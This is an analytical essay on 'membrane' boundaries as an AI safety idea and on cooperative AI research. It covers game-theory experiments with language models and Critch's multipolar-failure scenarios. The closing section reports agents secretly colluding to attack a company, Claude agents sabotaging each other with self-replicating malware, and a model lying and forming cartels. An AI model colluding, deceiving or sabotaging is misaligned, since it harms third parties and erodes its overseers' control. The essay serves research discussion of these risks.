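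Another objection comes from a commenter who imagines that Steve has an enemy, Bob, who knew him before the protective AI existed. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and hurts them. Steve never finds out, so nothing inside his membrane changes. Designers could add a rule against this, but the commenter argued that an AI cleverer than they are would find another way. The commenter would rather give each person influence over any preferences an AI adopts about that person, so that the AI has no wish to hurt them. This objection is strong against relying on boundaries to contain a hostile superintelligence but, as the commenter accepts, has less force against using them to check a weaker system.

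A more general objection is that any precise definition will either allow ways to torture someone without piercing anything or count so much of ordinary life as piercing that it must rely on implied consent. One reply pointed out that nobody has shown this for every possible definition. A later comment nevertheless conjectured something close to it, namely that a rule based only on the state of the membrane will almost always either let an adversary damage the inside or restrict the being too much. If so, Critch's attempt to put boundaries before preferences can succeed only in part, because the rule will need some information about what the being inside wants.

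### When crossing a boundary is right

A commenter on Lakin's compilation argued that no single rule about boundaries can be a complete ethics, because crossing a boundary is sometimes right. The commenter's examples were a surgeon cutting through a patient's skin and killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would have approved of. The commenter also described an AI that runs the whole economy until humans can no longer look after themselves and then stops, which would let humanity die without violating any boundary.

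A respondent answered the surgery example by pointing to consent, and the economy example by calling the AI's broken promise a kind of theft. The second answer works only if the AI made a promise. For the wartime killing, the respondent tentatively suggested minimising the net number of violations, then objected that this comes close to utilitarianism. A rule against ever crossing a boundary forbids killing a gunman who is about to kill two people. A rule that minimises crossings permits it, but also permits killing one bystander to save two others. The problem was left unresolved, and it is hard to avoid under davidad's wording, since defending one being may require force against another.

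Better defences would make some of these choices unnecessary. Lakin suggests protecting critical computers with cryptography, so that a program can read or change only the resources it holds keys for. A commenter similarly favoured technology that helps membranes defend themselves. In the attack game, such defences lower an attacker's chance of success without anyone having to decide whom to shoot.

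### Limiting one AI, or checking what any AI does

One commenter on Lakin's 2024 post thought the approach too complicated, since a model of membranes at every scale could be more complex than the AI it was supposed to restrain. The commenter favored simpler safeguards, like the plug that somebody removes to keep a nuclear weapon from detonating by accident, or the concrete that engineers put around fire hazards. For AI, this would mean that designers should give each system a narrow task, freeze its learned parameters and wipe its memory when the task ends, so a bricklaying robot would start afresh after every wall.

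The reply was that the membranes in question belong to humans and other creatures. Limiting one AI does not protect them from a more capable AI that somebody else builds. The first participant answered that if unrestricted AI achieves *k* times as much with the same resources, people using restricted AI can still compete as long as they have more than *k* times the resources. The participant guessed that *k* is below 2, because machine designs show diminishing returns and transformative technologies such as nanotechnology need investment up front, but called this an assumption. If the guess is wrong, this becomes another case of unequal power.

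On complexity, the replier argued that people could use difficult mathematics to check simple safety margins, as they do in rocketry. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that safety must never involve difficult mathematics. It remains unclear whether this particular mathematics can check safety margins for AI, and the thread contains no worked check of any action by an AI.

### Which boundaries count

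Even a person has no sharp boundary, since gut microbes, an artificial leg and a notes app are all connected to the brain, some more closely than others. Fuzzy boundaries are a manageable problem because Critch's definition includes the word "approximate" and infiltration comes in degrees.

It is harder to decide which boundaries to include. A commenter argued that two friends who work well together form a being with a membrane of its own, and that the same holds for a family, a company or a city. The commenter proposed adding up the damage over all possible membranes, with weights that would give individual humans most of the total. For a finite list of boundaries *b*, the quantity to keep low would be

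Σ *w*_b × (damage to *b*)

When somebody asked why designers should not just specify the humans by hand, the commenter mentioned dogs, and people outside the group the designers chose to protect. But it is not obvious how to derive the weights from the causal structure of the world. If a company counts for more than a person, the formula may favour harming the person to save the company, so choosing *w* raises Miller's question of which humans an AI should serve. A sum also lets the interests of many outweigh those of one, as total welfare does, which a rule protecting every boundary was meant to prevent.

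Researchers have not settled how to find the boundaries formally. Bodies move and replace their material, so a fixed set of physical variables will not track a person for long. In November 2023, Abram Demski challenged the formalism in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, with the qualification "unless they're non-causal". Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]* lists it among several dozen LessWrong posts, most of them from 2022 to 2024, when researchers also held a workshop on the mathematics. The list also includes Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, from December 2025, which is about identifying agents. None of the listed titles mentions a way to choose the weights, though the list covers only one forum.

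## Whether cooperation between AI systems needs research of its own

In the comment that makes the central claim, the gears to ascension also calls projects on collective intelligence and cooperative learning promising. They praise talks from a workshop at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics about groups of computing nodes that solve problems together, and mention the Simons Institute's talks on social networks and cooperative game theory. Cooperative game theory usually assumes that players can make binding agreements, and studies which coalitions they would form and how they would divide the gains. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cannot make such agreements, so cooperation has to rest on the threat of retaliation.

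They expect a significant part of cooperative AI to be making AI good at mapping trade-offs, explaining them, and mediating between people whose preferences conflict. When the shared well yields 600 litres a day, a mediator could show both households that they can each accept any split that gives the owner between 300 and 400 litres. The households would then only have to settle who gets the remaining 100 litres.

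Cooperative AI studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and help people cooperate, and the field is broad enough to include all of this. Conitzer (2024) describes the subject of *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* as many AI agents, humans and institutions, and what can go wrong between them. One example is the flash crash of 2010, when interacting algorithms helped send the Dow Jones index down for no good fundamental reason.

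The gears to ascension has asked people to publish fewer ideas on making AI useful, but allows an exception. Some of this work would have to qualify for that exception, because an AI that bargains better makes its owner more competitive.

### Mediation between people

The best-known test of AI mediation is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements meant to express the group's common ground, then revised them after the members criticised a draft. The experiments involved 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Opinions within the groups also moved closer together.

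This bears directly on the writer's suggestion, because the participants disagreed with one another. But they only had to endorse a statement, and nobody had to give up any water. Their preference for the system over human mediators was also modest, although a system that only matches a human mediator could still be valuable if it can serve far more groups.

### Leaving cooperation to aligned AI

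In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch argued for studying interaction. In the main story, companies adopt software that can manage staff and make business decisions, and those that hold out fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. They sell people cheap goods for a while, but eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't. The ending stays the same when Critch varies which jobs the software takes first and whether the banks adapt, because competitive pressure drives the process no matter who carries out each step. Critch therefore wants to change how the companies interact as well as each AI's goals.

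In the comments, the alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano objected that the AIs in the story had failed their principals. Christiano asked how companies could abandon their shareholders if all their machines served those shareholders, and why an aligned AI chief executive would not explain to the board where things were heading.

Kosoy then argued that once people can align an AI with one principal, they can have it design cooperative AI for them. Kosoy added that uncooperative AIs would have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. Kosoy found it plausible that cooperation reduces to single-principal alignment, but said the question definitely needed more research. Carl Shulman, another participant, agreed that aligned systems could do the technical work once they were smart enough, but thought the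 more important coordination problems come earlier, between the humans developing AI.

Christiano added that coordination among reasonably aligned AIs would closely resemble coordination among people, so improving existing institutions would generally be worth more than technical work on groups of learning agents. There is at least one clear difference, since programs can read each other's source code and people cannot inspect each other in this way. *Some new results in Open Source Game Theory* (Tsimerman, 2026) surveys agents that use this ability to resolve prisoner's dilemmas. For example, a program can be written to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one player switches to a program that defects, the other player's program defects too.

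Critch answered the objections with a story about a company board that meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct the AI's course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to carry on without them. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but it obeys. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement. Critch sees this as a failure of bargaining, but Christiano sees an AI that keeps its owners content while drifting from what they really want as a central example of misalignment.

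The practical disagreement between Critch and Christiano is about where one more researcher would do the most good. Critch would have that researcher work on bargaining, expecting trillion-dollar companies to work hard on making AI do what they want in any case. Christiano doubts that commercial incentives are enough, since owners may be satisfied with a system that only appears to do a good job. Critch's personal estimates were at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would drive humanity extinct this century by each loosening control over its technology, and at most about a 3 per cent chance for a takeover by a single power. Critch accepted that a solution requires being good at both cooperation and alignment.

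Delegation also depends on whom the designer works for. An AI aligned with one principal will look for the arrangement that suits that principal best. This may be enough when both sides gain from a deal, but if the principal is strong enough to win outright, a perfectly aligned AI could recommend attacking. Even if delegation works, it changes only who does the research. The writer's central claim stands, because the AIs would still have to settle the conflicts.

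One LessWrong commenter divides the problem into capability and intent. Capability matters because an AI pursuing a goal among other agents has to account for how its plans depend on theirs, which may be harder than ordinary competence. Intent matters because an AI's preferences affect how readily it cooperates, and designers might be able to influence those preferences even if they fail to align the AI fully.

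*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) surveys the conditions under which technical work on preventing conflict between AIs adds anything. It adds nothing if capable AIs would avoid costly conflict anyway, or if aligning each one with its principal would be enough to prevent it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) defines a conflict as costly if some other outcome would have been better for everyone involved. By this definition, a long war is costly if it ends at a border both sides could have agreed on beforehand, but an effortless conquest is not, because no outcome the victim would prefer is better for the conqueror. Greater capability should help AIs avoid wars of this kind, but it should not help them avoid such conquests.

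### Language models in social dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives work against the common good. They told each model to maximise its own points, ran nearly every combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions. In single rounds with nothing added to encourage cooperation, the recent models almost always defected.

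The researchers then kept the same models and changed the rules. In some versions, players met the same partner repeatedly or saw the records of new partners. In others, they could let a program called a mediator play for them, or accept a contract that imposed payments between them. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. A mediator can have a similar effect by announcing that it will cooperate for both players if both let it choose their moves, but will defect on behalf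 of the one who does if the other refuses.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each kind of arrangement can sustain full cooperation among rational players, though arrangements that depend on further rounds need those rounds to be likely enough. In practice, the arrangements differed greatly. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 100 means that everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulating users who kept switching to whichever models scored best.

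| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 32 | not calculated |
| Repeated play | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

The last column is relevant to the writer's prediction that evolution will converge on peaceful agents. In this experiment, selection brought almost complete cooperation when the rules rewarded it through repeated play, mediators or contracts. Without these, selection drove out the more cooperative models and left everyone slightly worse off.

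The contracts are also some evidence for Kosoy's view, since models with selfish instructions wrote and chose terms that recovered most of the lost payoff. But the experimenters supplied the enforcement, and no player could win by force. Rival nations or AIs would have to build the enforcement themselves, and a strong enough rival could refuse to take part. The gains were uneven. Under contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 on this scale, while a version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. A high total can include a bad deal for one party, which matters if the aim is to satisfy as many beings as possible.

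GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, cooperated about half the time in most of the games when there was no arrangement, but earned the least in repeated play and with mediators and contracts. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation in repeated public goods games, where players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot, while traditional models did better. Capability seems to help models use a good arrangement but not to make them cooperate without one. This is a problem for anyone who expects intelligence alone to bring peace, but less so for Kosoy, whose argument assumes that the AI is aligned with somebody who wants cooperation.

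Models also differ greatly in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison is imperfect, because Opus and eight other frontier models met only scripted opponents, in one trial per pairing, while the other sixteen models also played one another. The paper also reports 54,560 trials in one part of a study that it says had 51,906 in total. Still, after an opponent cooperated, Opus cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time and Nano 2.1 per cent, so most of the gap is probably real.

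These dispositions can change quickly. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive versions, while Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. These results describe particular models and are weak evidence of what later AIs will do.

The last round of the ten-round games matters more for the writer's argument, because a player who defects there faces no retaliation, much like an attacker who wins for good. Gemini 3 Pro kept its cooperation rate above 54 per cent through round nine, then always defected in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that it may simply not reason backwards from the end of the game. If the first explanation is right, training can produce some restraint where the threat of retaliation cannot.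 But only a few points were at stake, so this is weak evidence about how an AI would act if it had a chance to take power.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), no model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma fell within the 20 to 50 per cent range found in human studies. Several of the models Affonso tested did fall within it, so the results depend on which models researchers choose and how they set up the game. In a public goods game, where people's contributions usually decline, seven of eleven models contributed more at the end than at the start. These findings concern today's systems and are mainly a warning against using them as stand-ins for people.

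### When agents cooperate too well

Cooperation between AIs can itself be dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, warns of collusion as well as conflict, and of groups with dangerous goals or capabilities that "cannot be ascribed to any individual". Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that this has now happened. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately secretly coordinated an attack on another company, and one of them reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing it.

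It is unclear how much of this the group caused. Anderson notes that the agents probably found one another only because they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task. That fits Christiano's view that the problem starts with individual misalignment.

Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to the conflict over the well. Anthropic gave Claude agents working on the same codebase incompatible instructions about which programming language to convert it to. The agents tried to stop one another and often went to extremes, including sabotage with self-replicating malware. The conflict came from the instructions, as the writer would expect, but a defender of single-principal alignment could fairly reply that no principal had asked for malware.

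Training can make agents too cooperative or not cooperative enough. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent. Anthropic found that training Claude to do business tasks and to resist hostile agents led it to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated market, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic dropped that training. Anyone who wants more cooperative AI therefore has to specify whom it should cooperate with and on what.

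The startup Softmax hopes that agents can learn this from living in groups. Its chief executive, Emmett Shear, wants agents to become aligned with one another before they become more capable. *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, groups Softmax with work that tries to align institutions, markets and the drives within a single AI. It estimates that the area has the equivalent of five to ten full-time researchers, which lends some support to Critch's view that such questions are neglected.

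A LessWrong commenter objected that Softmax's agents all have the same capability and compete against other teams of themselves, so the work does not address what happens between unequal agents. The commenter also rejected Shear's analogy with cancer, because a tumour never becomes more capable than the body it came from, but AI may become more capable than humanity. This is a serious objection to treating Softmax's work as an answer to the writer's problem, which includes humans and animals living alongside much stronger AIs. Cooperation among Softmax's agents may depend on roughly equal power, like the cooperation that Millidge describes. A direct test would be to train a group of equals, make one of them far stronger, and see whether it still cooperates with the rest.
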